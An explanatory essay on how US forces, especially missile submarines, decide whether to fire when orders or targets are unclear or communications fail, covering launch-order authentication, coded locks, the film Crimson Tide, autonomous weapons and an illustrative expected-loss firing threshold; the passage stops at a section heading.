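# Human judgement and fixed rules in lethal decisions when communications are ambiguous or lost

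## What has to be decided when an order or a target is unclear?

Armed forces normally use lethal force only when someone with authority has ordered or permitted it and the people who fire have good reason to think the target is hostile. In war either condition can be in doubt. A message arrives incomplete, a radar shows something that could be a missile or nothing, or a crew loses contact with its headquarters. The crew must still decide whether to fire, and holding fire also has consequences.

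Military organisations prepare for such moments in two ways. They can write a fixed rule that states in advance what to do under given conditions and leaves nothing to weigh, or they can rely on someone's judgement of the whole situation, including facts that no rule foresaw. In the United States, the choice matters most for the Navy's missile submarines, whose crews could receive a nuclear launch order while hidden and largely out of contact, and for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In both cases, somebody has to decide beforehand how much to leave to the person or software at the other end of a poor communications link.

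### Three kinds of missing information

When an order is unclear, the people receiving it have to decide whether they have been told to fire. Bomber crews of Strategic Air Command, which ran US nuclear bombers in the Cold War, faced this question in the late 1950s. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew in the air that heard an order to go on to its target had to check the order with base command and put the message through several cross-checks before obeying it.

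Even when an order is clear, the facts may be in doubt. A crew instructed to retaliate against an attack may not know whether there is one. The head of the Air Force warned in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a 1958 paper later published by the State Department, that future early-warning radars would be prone to false targets. Operators would at first be unable to say for certain whether missiles were on their way.

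Another question is whether anyone can still stop an attack once the communications link is lost. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile that uses a computer-vision program to find its target where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but after that nobody can overrule it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, points out that some guided missiles already work much like this.

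These gaps need different remedies. Extra codes and checks help a crew that doubts its order, but they cannot show whether a radar blip is a missile, and a better radar does not restore a lost communications link. The gaps also make each other worse, because a crew that has lost communications cannot ask for a garbled order to be repeated or ask whether anyone else sees the same blip.

### How communications degrade

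The main obstacle to communicating with submarines is sea water, which absorbs radio waves, high frequencies much faster than low ones. According to Singh and Pal's *Submarine Communications* (1993), very low frequency signals, which most of the world's navies then used, reached only 8 to 10 metres below the surface. To receive ordinary radio, a submarine must slow down and come near the surface, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program* notes that both make it easier to detect. A captain who wants a better link must therefore accept a higher risk of being found.

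Lower radio frequencies reach deeper underwater but carry less information. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies* explains that the amount of information a signal can carry is proportional to its frequency, and that the ideal transmitting antenna is about as long as the wave. At very low frequency that means 10 to 100 kilometres, so shore stations transmit and submarines mostly listen. Until 2004 the US Navy also ran an extremely low frequency transmitter in Wisconsin and Michigan, whose signals reached hundreds of metres underwater. It sent short coded groups of letters, one way only, often to call a submarine up to a depth where it could receive more. A crew that receives only part of a message on a one-way channel cannot use that channel to ask for the rest.

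Enemies can also disrupt communications deliberately. Against drones, they most often use jamming, which drowns out a radio signal, and Horowitz cites the war in Ukraine as proof that electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. A nuclear war would disrupt communications much more widely. Explosions may disrupt the higher frequencies and an enemy may destroy satellites, so the Navy keeps very low frequency radio as a backup. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, add electromagnetic pulse (the burst of energy from a nuclear detonation that can knock out electronics), cyber attacks and deception with AI to these threats. They warn that AI could corrupt either the orders or the sensor data. A crew may not notice false information arriving over a working link, though it will usually notice when a link goes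 dead.

Sometimes people on the same side cause the fault. In November 1979 someone put a tape for a military exercise into a US warning computer, which then showed an all-out Soviet missile attack. All the links worked, but the content they carried was wrong. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) recounts the episode, though it gives the year as 1980.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines an instruction on the reliability of nuclear communications from US Strategic Command, which now directs the country's nuclear forces. Testers grade the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos over twelve months. Connectivity of 99% is satisfactory, and anything under 96% is unacceptable. The armed services must also estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid emergency action message, the short coded message that carries orders to nuclear forces, and to complete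 every step in time. The results are secret. Hayes objects that planners leave this probability out of their estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target, so the probability that the whole chain works, from message to detonation, remains unknown.

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost connectivity with the nuclear force once in 27 months, though he could not really explain why a system built some fifty years earlier worked so well. This peacetime record is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how the network would perform under attack.

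### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

A crew in doubt can err by firing without a valid order or at the wrong target, or by failing to fire when it should have. Without better information, steps that make one error less likely tend to make the other more likely. How sure a crew should be before firing therefore depends on how bad each error would be.

A wrongful launch of nuclear missiles is about as harmful as an error can be. It could kill millions, it would invite retaliation, and nobody could reverse it. In its 1958 memorandum, the Air Force was willing to launch bombers on uncertain warning because they could come home if the alarm was false, but it was not willing to launch missiles, which could not return. The planning staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign and military policy body, took the same view two years later. In a paper that Burr reproduces, the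 staff thought it "questionable" to rely on a warning system alone when firing missiles that no one could recall.

The risk of waiting varies even among nuclear weapons. Missiles in fixed silos may be lost if their commanders wait for proof of an attack, and the early-warning radars of the 1960s were expected to give at most fifteen minutes' notice. That is the case for launching on warning, before the attack lands. An undetected submarine can usually wait and still fire later, so its crew has far less reason to hurry, although a crew that never acts on a valid order defeats the purpose of having the submarine.

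A ship under missile attack is in nearly the opposite position. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down threats close to a ship, has very little time to act. The ship may be lost with many of its crew if the gun doesn't fire at a real missile, whereas firing at nothing only wastes ammunition. But self-defence justifies firing quickly only when few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, because a mistaken engagement can kill everyone on board one of them.

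### Most procedures mix rules with judgement

The Air Force's "Fail Safe" procedure gave bomber crews a simple, fixed rule. They flew towards their targets as far as a set point and had to turn round if no coded order to continue had reached them by then, whatever the reason for the silence. Time compared the procedure to the dead man's throttle on a train. If the driver dies, the pressure on a pedal or lever is released and the train makes an emergency stop, even in a bad place to stop.

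Yet the whole procedure involved a good deal of judgement. In the 1958 memorandum the head of the Air Force told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, that he had already instructed the commander of Strategic Air Command to launch the alert bombers automatically in a "defense emergency". That was a fixed rule, but someone had to judge whether an emergency existed and whether to send the bombers on. The officers who wrote the turn-back rule had also judged, years ahead and in calm conditions, that wrongly sending a bomber home would do less harm than wrongly sending one to Moscow.

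With the Phalanx, a person decides when to apply the fixed rule. A sailor normally controls the gun, but Horowitz explains that when more threats approach than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. US nuclear warheads also combine a fixed rule with human judgement. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on nuclear weapons, describes a switch that opens only on one pattern of electrical pulses and locks on any other. Designers may not store the pattern in the weapon, so a human being has to enter it.

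So the choice usually involves both rules and judgement, and most disputes are about who exercises judgement and where in the sequence it stops.

### The always/never problem

Avoiding both errors is a formal requirement for US nuclear weapons, which must always work when the president properly orders their use and never detonate otherwise. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem. Measures that serve one goal can harm the other. A permissive action link, a coded lock on a weapon or launcher, stops a crew from firing on its own, but it also stops the crew from firing if everyone who holds the code is dead. Predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance for stated circumstances, lets them fire if their leaders are dead but makes it harder to prevent them from firing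 on their own.

Engineers work to numerical limits on the "never" side. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. These limits apply to the hardware, so they offer no protection if a crew follows every procedure correctly but acts on a bad message.

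Narang classifies nuclear forces by what happens when they lose contact with central command. Forces that "fail safe" cannot fire without central input, while in forces that "fail deadly" the people holding the weapons can still use them. Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire at some point, because someone must eventually be able to launch, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. A crew may be physically able to launch without having the authority to do so.

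The literature uses "positive control" in two senses that imply opposite outcomes for a crew that hears nothing. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system called "Positive Control" for the bomber force, and the National Security Archive describes its purpose as keeping alert aircraft in their orbits unless they received an order to attack. For Narang, however, a state that favours positive control builds a force that its crews can still use after losing contact with the top leadership, and Hayes uses the term for the assurance that weapons "always can be used". It is clearer to ask whether the crew is able to fire without a message and whether it is permitted to.

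### Who decides, and where the human stands

Under a Department of Defense directive, only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. The military command centre in the Pentagon supports the decision, and Strategic Command's operations centre in Nebraska can send the emergency action message to silos, bombers and submarines. The message can also go through command aircraft. The crews who receive it mostly follow procedure, checking that it is genuine and then carrying it out. Those at the top of the chain make nearly all the judgements about whether to use the weapons.

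Conventional forces spread judgement more widely. Governments and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, the orders that define when and how personnel may use force. A commander then approves a mission, and an operator, pilot or gunner often decides whether a particular contact fits the rules.

When a weapon does part of this work itself, people commonly describe the human's role by its position relative to a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets with no further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these labels to the Pentagon's categories, and counts "fire and forget" missiles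 as in the loop because a person has picked the target.

The labels assume a working link whenever the person is away from the weapon. If the link fails, a weapon that needs approval for each attack cannot make a new one. A weapon that a person only supervises may carry on with nobody able to stop it, which puts the human out of the loop whatever its designers called it. Much of the military interest in autonomy comes from the possibility of losing the link. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems might not be able to.

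Horowitz would drop the "loop" language for these weapons because he thinks it suggests continuous human oversight that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. In his view, the important human decision is the accountable one to use force, made before the weapon is launched. That is a fair description of a missile that flies for a minute or two, but it is less reassuring for an aircraft that may search for hours, because the facts behind the original decision have more time to change. People also still disagreed over what "autonomous weapons" meant in July 2026, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons.

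Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Cortino and Murphy point out that no legal framework yet requires the nuclear-armed states to do so.

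## How does a US missile submarine decide whether a launch order is valid?

The crew of a US missile submarine does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If the president orders a strike, the crew receives an emergency action message and must confirm that it is genuine before acting on it. Most of this check follows a fixed rule set by the Navy. The codes and detailed instructions are secret, but retired officers and outside analysts have published an outline of the procedure, which includes one point where the crew has to use judgement.

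### How an order reaches the crew

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became one of the best-known critics of US launch procedures, describes how a launch order reaches the crews in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). By his account, the Pentagon's command centre first checks the president's identity with a code nicknamed the "biscuit". Staff then write the message and send it directly to the crews over several channels. This takes a couple of minutes, and submarines on alert could fire roughly fifteen minutes after the president gave the order.

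The launch order is shorter than a tweet. It identifies the war plan and the time to begin the strike, and it includes one code that unlocks the weapons and another that the crew checks against a code in its own safe. Mel Lyman, a retired submarine officer who managed a weapons safety programme at the Applied Physics Laboratory, explains in the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide* that the order is short because planners assumed a president under attack might have time to approve only one message. That message had to direct every part of the nuclear force at once, without ambiguity. The message doesn't include the president's reasons for ordering a strike, so even after confirming that the order is valid, the crew has almost no way to evaluate the decision behind it.

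### Checking the message

Lyman describes the checks in effect until October 1997. The message had to be in the exact format, and its coded values had to decode properly into forces, targets and a strike time. Its authenticator had to match, bit for bit, a sealed one kept on the submarine under two-person control, so that nobody could reach it alone. The message also had to make sense in the context in which it arrived.

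Several people checked a launch order separately, according to an article that John Weinstein, who worked in the Navy's nuclear warfare division, wrote for the Naval Submarine League in about 1988. A two-man team authenticated the message and worked out which missiles it released. The captain and the executive officer (the second-in-command) each verified the message and checked the team's result. These repeated checks protect against a careless mistake or a dishonest colleague, but less against a forged message that contains the right codes, because everyone compares the same message with the same sealed authenticator.

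If the message passed, the captain announced over the ship's loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The missile crew had to hear both before complying, so neither officer could start a launch alone. According to Weinstein, the captain could still stop the process at any time. Exercises and test launches use different words. Lyman writes that no drill ever includes the statement that nuclear weapons are released, so a sailor who heard it would know the order was real.

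The Navy trains crews to carry out a valid order without reconsidering the decision behind it. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania in which the crew simulated firing three missiles. The submarine's commander, John Cage, said nobody on board wanted a launch, but "if tasked, we are going to execute that mission."

Checking an order's format, decoding and authentication requires no judgement, since a code either matches or doesn't. The crew must also consider context, which Lyman does not define but which presumably includes whether a crisis was under way and whether the submarine's alert level had already gone up. Two competent officers could disagree about that, so applying the fixed rule still requires judgement.

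The rule also meant that judgement could only add a reason not to fire, because a message had to meet every condition. An implausible context could stop a message that had passed all the other checks, but even an alarming context could not make up for failed authentication. That suits a submarine, which can usually wait. The drawback is that in a surprise attack, a genuine order could seem implausible because nothing had led up to it.

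The Navy may since have replaced part of this judgement with another rule. In a 2017 New York Times article, which also appeared as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), Blair wrote that the Pentagon found a security flaw in the mid-1990s that could have let outsiders take control of the radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. Military officials told him that the Navy then required crews to verify any unexpected launch order through a second source before accepting it. In his 2018 article, he wrote that submarines would surface to confirm an order that arrived without a prior increase in alert.

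Control of a transmitter would not by itself give an intruder the codes, and Blair does not explain how a forged order would have passed authentication. His account also rests on interviews that outsiders cannot check. If his account is right, though, the Navy has accepted some delay and some risk of detection to protect against a false order in peacetime. In a crisis, when the alert level is already raised, submarines would lose that protection just as launch orders became more plausible.

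### The dispute in *Crimson Tide*

In the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*, Russian rebels have seized nuclear missiles and threaten to use them, and the submarine USS Alabama receives a complete, authenticated order to strike first. While the crew is preparing to launch, a second message starts to arrive, but an enemy submarine attacks and cuts off the radio. The crew can tell only that the message concerned a missile launch from the fragment they received.

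The captain insists that the valid order stands and that an incomplete message cannot override it. The executive officer replies that the missing part could be a cancellation and that they must restore the radio before they fire. Each tries to remove the other from command, and the crew splits. The second message turns out to have been a cancellation, and a naval inquiry decides that each man was both right and wrong.

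Lyman responded that "it doesn't work that way and never has." Every missile submarine captain he had met was fully aware of the nuclear rules of engagement, so he found the confusion on board unbelievable. He was also unimpressed by the film's closing caption, which said that new codes from 1997 would prevent such an event. Even within the film's story, the caption is wrong, because both officers agree that the first order is authentic and disagree about whether it is still in force. A better code would help to show that an order was genuine when the command centre sent it, but not whether it had since been cancelled.

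Lyman does not discuss the cut-off message, but other published accounts partly support each officer. Kelley, an analyst at a defence contractor, wrote in January 1988 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, that nothing can happen until a crew has received an emergency action message perfectly and verified it. If that applies to every such message, the captain is right that a fragment cannot cancel anything. But the system does allow for the cancellation that worries the executive officer. Weinstein wrote that national leaders could "turn off" a submarine after giving it a launch order, and that the submarine would be very likely to receive the instruction. The Pentagon's list of nuclear command functions, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, includes terminating the use of weapons as well as ordering it.

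The crew is under time pressure because the order contains a coordinated strike time, and missing it may disrupt the rest of the plan. Blair doubts that cancelling an order would work in practice. If Strategic Command rushed to stop an order that the Pentagon had already sent, he thinks the termination order would almost certainly arrive too late.

The public record does not show whether the first order still binds the captain after a fragment of a second message arrives. The Navy may treat a valid order as binding until a complete and valid cancellation replaces it, or it may require the captain to treat the fragment as a change in context and seek a repeat before firing. Lyman's wording slightly favours the first reading, because he ties the context check to the moment when the crew receives the order. But he was summarising a secret procedure for general readers, so one phrase is weak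 evidence. Nobody has published how long a captain may wait, or what he must do if the radio cannot be repaired.

The crew may well have a clear rule for this, as Lyman implies. If so, whoever wrote the rule faced the film's dilemma and had to decide in advance how likely the missing text was to be a cancellation and how much harm a delay would do.

### Could submarines receive their orders?

The plot of *Crimson Tide* depends on a broken radio, and many defence analysts in the 1980s saw communications as the missile submarine's main weakness. Kelley called the links few, fragile and one-way. Shore transmitters would not survive long in a nuclear war. The extremely low frequency system took about fifteen minutes to send even a simple signal, and a single nuclear weapon could destroy it. That left the Navy's TACAMO aircraft, which relay orders to submarines by very low frequency radio. GAO's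 *The Navy's Strategic Communications Systems* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, had already described them as the Navy's only survivable link to its missile submarines. Kelley pointed out that the aircraft would need fuel, maintenance, rested crews and clear runways during a nuclear war.

Kelley was just as troubled by the lack of a reply. A president who ordered a submarine to destroy a command bunker could not tell whether the submarine had received the order, launched the missile or survived. He expected command to "devolve toward massive retaliation" as communications got worse, because a president can change a limited plan only if he knows what his forces have done.

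W. J. Holland, a retired rear admiral who had directed strategic and theatre nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, argued the opposite in the same issue of *Proceedings*. He wrote that a missile submarine on alert was in constant communication with the national command system. A very low frequency message began to arrive at the submarine before it reached the launch centres of land-based missiles, because the land route had more relays and switching stations. The shore stations broadcast continuously, on many frequencies and from widely separated places. Longer-range missiles had also let submarines patrol closer to the transmitters, which made the signals harder to jam.

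Holland considered the aircraft much safer than Kelley did. The aircraft had been flying continuously since 1973 on random tracks over the ocean, and an enemy could not identify one until it transmitted. If every other means of communication failed, the Navy could pass on orders by linking the powerful radio stations on its ships into a network.

He did not think a submarine needed to answer. Submarines listen to their broadcasts the way hog farmers listen to the morning prices on the radio, without calling the station. If both sides know the rules, even silence is informative. For instance, losing the extremely low frequency signal would prompt a submarine to come up and try its other channels. A late order did not trouble him either, since a hidden submarine can wait.

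Holland and Kelley were partly answering different questions. Kelley wanted to know whether a president could manage a long, limited nuclear war through submarines, while Holland mainly wanted to show that an order to retaliate would arrive. Holland has the better evidence on his narrower question. Weinstein reports that an agency outside the Navy evaluated communications on every patrol and found the connection to submarines on alert virtually unbroken over two decades. But no one attacked the transmitters during those patrols. Holland also said that the extremely low frequency system, which the Navy no longer has, removed a "nagging doubt" about reaching submarines in time.

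A submarine has to give up some stealth to get good reception. Rozmus, in *SSBN Security*, recalls that until 1968 the Atlantic Fleet's missile submarines had orders to put continuous reception first, keeping their missiles ready second, and avoiding detection third. In 1968 a new plan put staying undetected first and reception second. A crew that asks for confirmation of a doubtful message therefore acts against its highest peacetime priority.

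### Why the Navy long did without locks

Until 1997, a submarine's crew could fire its missiles using only what was on board. Commodore Theodore Lewin, who ran the Navy staff's strategic submarine division, told Congress in 1985 that it was "procedurally" impossible to launch without a presidential command. When asked, he confirmed that the machinery did not require the president to unlock it. Other US nuclear weapons had permissive action links (coded locks) by then.

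In *On Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League letter replying to Lyman, Holland traces these locks to a diplomatic problem in 1950s Europe, where aircraft of NATO allies carried American nuclear weapons. The pilots could not release the weapons without a number from the American unit on the base, which received it only after authorisation. Holland pictures a young Air Force captain standing by the runway with the number on a large blackboard. The arrangement kept the weapons under American control and eased worries such as Turkey's about arming Greek aircraft.

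The Air Force later put locks on Minuteman, its main land-based missile, when it cut the launch crew from four people, as on the older Titan, to two. In both cases the lock made up for having very few trusted Americans in control of the weapon. The Navy argued that a lock would be redundant on a submarine, because launching a missile was complicated and already required many people.

Other arguments concerned reliability. Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary in the 1960s, said submarines went without the locks because an authorising code might fail to reach a boat deep underwater. Jerry Miller, who had taken part in a 1961 war game about the survival of missile submarines, worried in the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions* that locks would make the newer Trident missiles less reliable and so weaken deterrence. He thought the critics did not understand the "special trust and confidence" that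 the country placed in its officers. He did not estimate the loss in reliability, but suggested that young officers work it out.

McNamara's argument is hard to reconcile with Holland's confidence in submarine communications, because if orders reach submarines dependably, an unlocking code should too. Kelley drew the obvious conclusion that the Navy had found enough trouble with its communications to seek an exemption from "a critically important protection of the president's authority."

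A crew that may not fire without an order already depends on receiving a message, so including the unlock code in that message adds little to the dependence. The lock makes the biggest difference when no order arrives, because a crew with no lock could still fire, though without authority. Neither Holland nor Lyman defends the old system on the grounds that it left crews able to do this.

The Navy had a stronger argument about the number of people a launch requires. Even Kelley accepted that "a Captain Queeg", the unstable commander in the novel *The Caine Mutiny*, could not start a war alone. He objected that a whole crew physically could, a point he took partly from Blair's earlier work on nuclear command. The Navy guarded against this by screening its personnel, dividing the keys among several officers and requiring separate checks.

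The protection gained by requiring many people for a launch depended on how independent they were. Most of them would have acted on the two announcements without seeing the message, so the number who would have had to be mistaken or disloyal was probably much smaller than the number needed to fire. The argument that numbers gave protection was weaker still for smaller ships. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990), some independent experts feared that new nuclear cruise missiles would give more sailors access to weapons they could launch without approval. Barry Blechman, who directed a security research centre in Washington, told the paper that there was "absolutely no excuse" for the Navy to lack locks.

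The critics could also overrate locks. Blair (2015) maintains that before 1977 Minuteman crews had to set their unlocking panel to eight zeros, a code they all knew, but the Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. If Blair is right, the Air Force's locks did nothing to stop its crews for years, and its missiles relied on procedure as the Navy's did, but with far fewer people involved.

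### The 1992 commission and the 1997 system

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a review of the safeguards in February 1990. He believed that the danger of deliberate war had fallen with the changes in the Soviet Union, but that the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch had not. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney later set up the Fail-Safe and Risk Reduction Commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The commission reported in 1992.

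Much of the commission's report is still classified, but NTI, which Nunn later co-founded, pieces together the public parts in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). The commission had to examine whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out a genuine order promptly. It also had to consider coded control devices for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile after launch.

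Nunn had wanted destruct devices because a missile in flight could not be called back. The Air Force and the Navy objected that an enemy might learn to trigger them and so disarm an American strike. NTI found little public information about what the commission recommended about the devices or how the Pentagon responded.

The evidence on coded controls is much better. Lyman reports that the commission recommended locking a critical component of the submarine's missile system in a safe that the crew could not open without a combination sent from outside. Cheney endorsed the findings. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994), William Perry, a later defense secretary, announced that a review of nuclear policy had recommended coded control devices for all US nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, by 1997. President Clinton then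 ordered this in a presidential directive.

Lyman insists that the system is a form of use control and not a permissive action link, because it locks the captain's key rather than the warheads or launchers. The crew cannot fire without this key. Before 1997, it was in a safe that the crew could open under two-person control. The Navy moved the key to a new safe, installed the system on every missile submarine in the summer of 1997 and brought it fully into effect on 1 October.

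The designers could not let the system delay a launch, change the length or format of the emergency action message, or make the missiles less reliable. It had to work with both versions of the Trident missile and allow maintenance, test launches and, in an emergency, the jettisoning of a missile. It also could not alter equipment shared with Britain. The British government declined to tell Parliament whether its own Trident submarines would carry such devices (Hansard, 1995).

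The Navy had the crew derive the combination from an unlocking value in the order, which avoided a longer message. The value was presumably there already, because the same message went to all US nuclear forces and the others needed such a value. To avoid delay, the crew worked out the combination while carrying out the other steps.

The safe's design addresses both sides of the always/never problem. On the "always" side, it has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one opens the safe. If, for illustration, each lock had a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming and the faults were unrelated, both would jam only once in a million times. On the "never" side, the shore team that sets the combination works in two groups, each of which knows only half of it.

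According to Lyman, exercises and test launches in the first year went as designed. Those tests are relevant to the fear that a lock would stop a submarine from carrying out a genuine order, but they cannot show how the system would perform if transmitters were damaged and the submarine received only part of a message.

### What the second code adds

Lyman gives two reasons for the Navy's change. First, with the Cold War over, the commission was willing to let the submarine force "stand a little further back in the fox-hole" if that reduced the risk of nuclear war and left a credible nuclear option. Second, the new system would give the captain and his team much greater confidence that a launch order was valid. Lyman says the commission also considered the argument about the danger of a rogue crew and judged it as fallacious as it had been during the Cold War.

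That claim is striking because Nunn and Blechman had been worried about unauthorised launch. It comes from a submariner who worked on weapons safety, and it is hard to check because the commission's findings are secret. Whatever the commission's motive, a safe that the crew cannot open without an outside code also makes it harder for a crew to act on its own.

The reasoning about confidence is sound within limits. Separate organisations create, distribute and install the sealed authenticators and the unlocking values, and the two sets come together only at the top command centres, so someone who stole one set could not forge a complete order. If thefts of the two sets were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be the product of two small probabilities. Theft was a real danger, because a spy ring led by John Walker had sold the Navy's communications secrets to the Soviet Union for years.

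Holland was not persuaded, and in his letter he predicted that some people would keep demanding more restraints. He suspected that their real aim was nuclear disarmament, and he thought the demand for devices undervalued the selection and training of crews. Some critics no doubt did want disarmament, but that is an unlikely motive for Cheney, who ordered the change. Holland's suspicion also doesn't answer the argument that two independent codes give a captain better grounds for believing an order than one code does.

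Both codes still arrive in the same message, and the Pentagon command centre and its alternates hold all of them. Blair writes that when the codes match, crews assume the order came from the president. A match shows only that the order came from someone with access to both sets of codes. The check on the president's identity happens earlier, and the crew does not see it. A match also does not show that the attack warning behind the order was accurate or that the order was lawful.

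Official testing does not show how often a crew would catch a false launch order. Under the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses, test flights should begin with an exercise message where feasible, so crews practise the whole sequence, but the success rate the instruction calls for covers only valid orders. If a false order with the right codes arrived on a quiet day, the crew's remaining protections would be its sense that the message did not fit the situation and the second source that Blair says it must now consult.

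## When does a fixed rule do better than a commander's judgement?

The choice between a fixed rule and a crew's own judgement depends partly on how sure the crew needs to be before it fires. Doctors face a similar problem when a diagnosis is uncertain, because treatment may harm a healthy person and a sick person may get worse without it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic answer, which is to treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold that depends on the size of the two harms. The same calculation works for a crew deciding whether to fire.

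### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that firing is right, meaning that the order is valid and still in force, or that the target is hostile. Let L_false be the loss from firing wrongly and L_miss the loss from holding fire when firing was right. Both are measured against the correct action, which has a loss of zero.

Firing is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. Holding fire has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Firing is therefore the better choice only when

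p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so whoever sets it has to decide how many times worse one error is than the other, without needing to put an absolute value on a ship or a city.

The formula applies when no further information is available and the probability and the losses are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the losses. L_miss already includes the danger to the ship, so an officer would make a similar mistake by treating an aircraft as more likely to be hostile because a hit would sink the ship.

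All the numbers in the examples that follow are invented for illustration.

### A cut-off message

In *Crimson Tide*, a crew holds a valid launch order and a fragment of a later message. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the order still stands, and that a wrongful launch is 100 times as bad as a delayed one. If a delayed launch counts as a loss of 1, launching has an expected loss of 30 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.7, so the crew should wait. Launching would have the lower expected loss only if the chance that the order still stands were above 100/101, or about 0.99.

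This answer hardly depends on the exact figures. If a wrongful launch were only 50 times as bad as a delay, the threshold would still be 0.98. For a probability of 0.70 to justify firing, a wrongful launch would have to be less than about 2.3 times as bad. The captain and the executive officer could disagree widely about what the fragment probably said and still agree to wait. Little is lost by following a fixed rule in a case like this, because it gives the same answer as almost any reasonable judgement and the officers don't have to argue about it.

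But the loss from waiting is small only if the submarine can still launch later. Suppose an enemy is about to sink it, so the crew will have no later chance to launch. If missing the strike altogether counts as a loss of 50, the threshold drops to 100/150, or 0.67, and the same estimate of 0.70 narrowly favours firing. That figure treats a missed strike as half as bad as a wrongful nuclear launch, which many people would think far too high. With a much lower figure, the crew should hold fire even if this is its only chance to launch.

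More often, a later launch is possible but not certain. Let w be the chance that the submarine survives, receives the full message and can still fire. If the order stands, the expected loss from waiting is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 50. Waiting is better if w is more than about 15%, so even a fairly poor chance of launching later justifies holding fire.

Waiting has value here because the crew may learn something. If the radio stays dead, an hour later the crew will have the same estimate of 0.70 and less time left. A rule to wait therefore also has to cover how to look for the missing message and what to do when time runs out.

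*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, models a related choice as a series of decisions in which an intelligence analyst can issue an alert or wait for more evidence. It uses the mathematician Richard Bellman's method, which compares acting now with waiting one more period and then making the best available choice. In this model an alert is never truly false, "only premature", and it carries the same penalty either way. These assumptions are reasonable for an alert, which a government can cancel, but not for a missile launch. The model also leaves out how the analyst's decision might affect the crisis, although an enemy who sees forces go on alert may well react.

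### An unknown aircraft

A warship is tracking an aircraft it cannot identify. Suppose shooting down an airliner has a loss of 300 and letting an attacker hit the ship has a loss of 200. Shooting then has the lower expected loss only if the chance that the aircraft is hostile is above 300/500, or 0.60. Two officers with the same training look at the same display. One puts the chance at 0.55 and holds fire, while the other puts it at 0.65 and shoots.

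Both have applied the formula correctly. If the evidence really supports 0.60, firing and holding fire have the same expected loss of 120, so the disagreement doesn't affect the expected loss. But the lives of the people on the aircraft depend on which officer is on watch. Wider disagreements also increase the expected loss. If the evidence supports only 0.30 and a frightened officer reads it as 0.65, shooting has an expected loss of 210, compared with 60 for holding fire.

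Officers may also disagree about the losses. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. It makes sense for patients to choose that weight because they bear both harms, but a captain's mistaken shot kills other people. A captain who counts the lives of his own crew double has an L_miss of 400 and a threshold of 0.43, and would fire on an estimate of 0.55. A government can reasonably decide not to let the captain choose this weight. Its rules of engagement can set how much evidence an officer needs while leaving the officer to assess the evidence.

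A stricter rule would also replace the estimate, for example by requiring officers to fire if an aircraft has ignored two warnings and is descending towards the ship, and otherwise to hold fire. Both officers would then do the same thing. But an airliner with a faulty radio could meet both conditions while descending to a nearby airport, and an attacker that stayed level would not.

### Rules and standards

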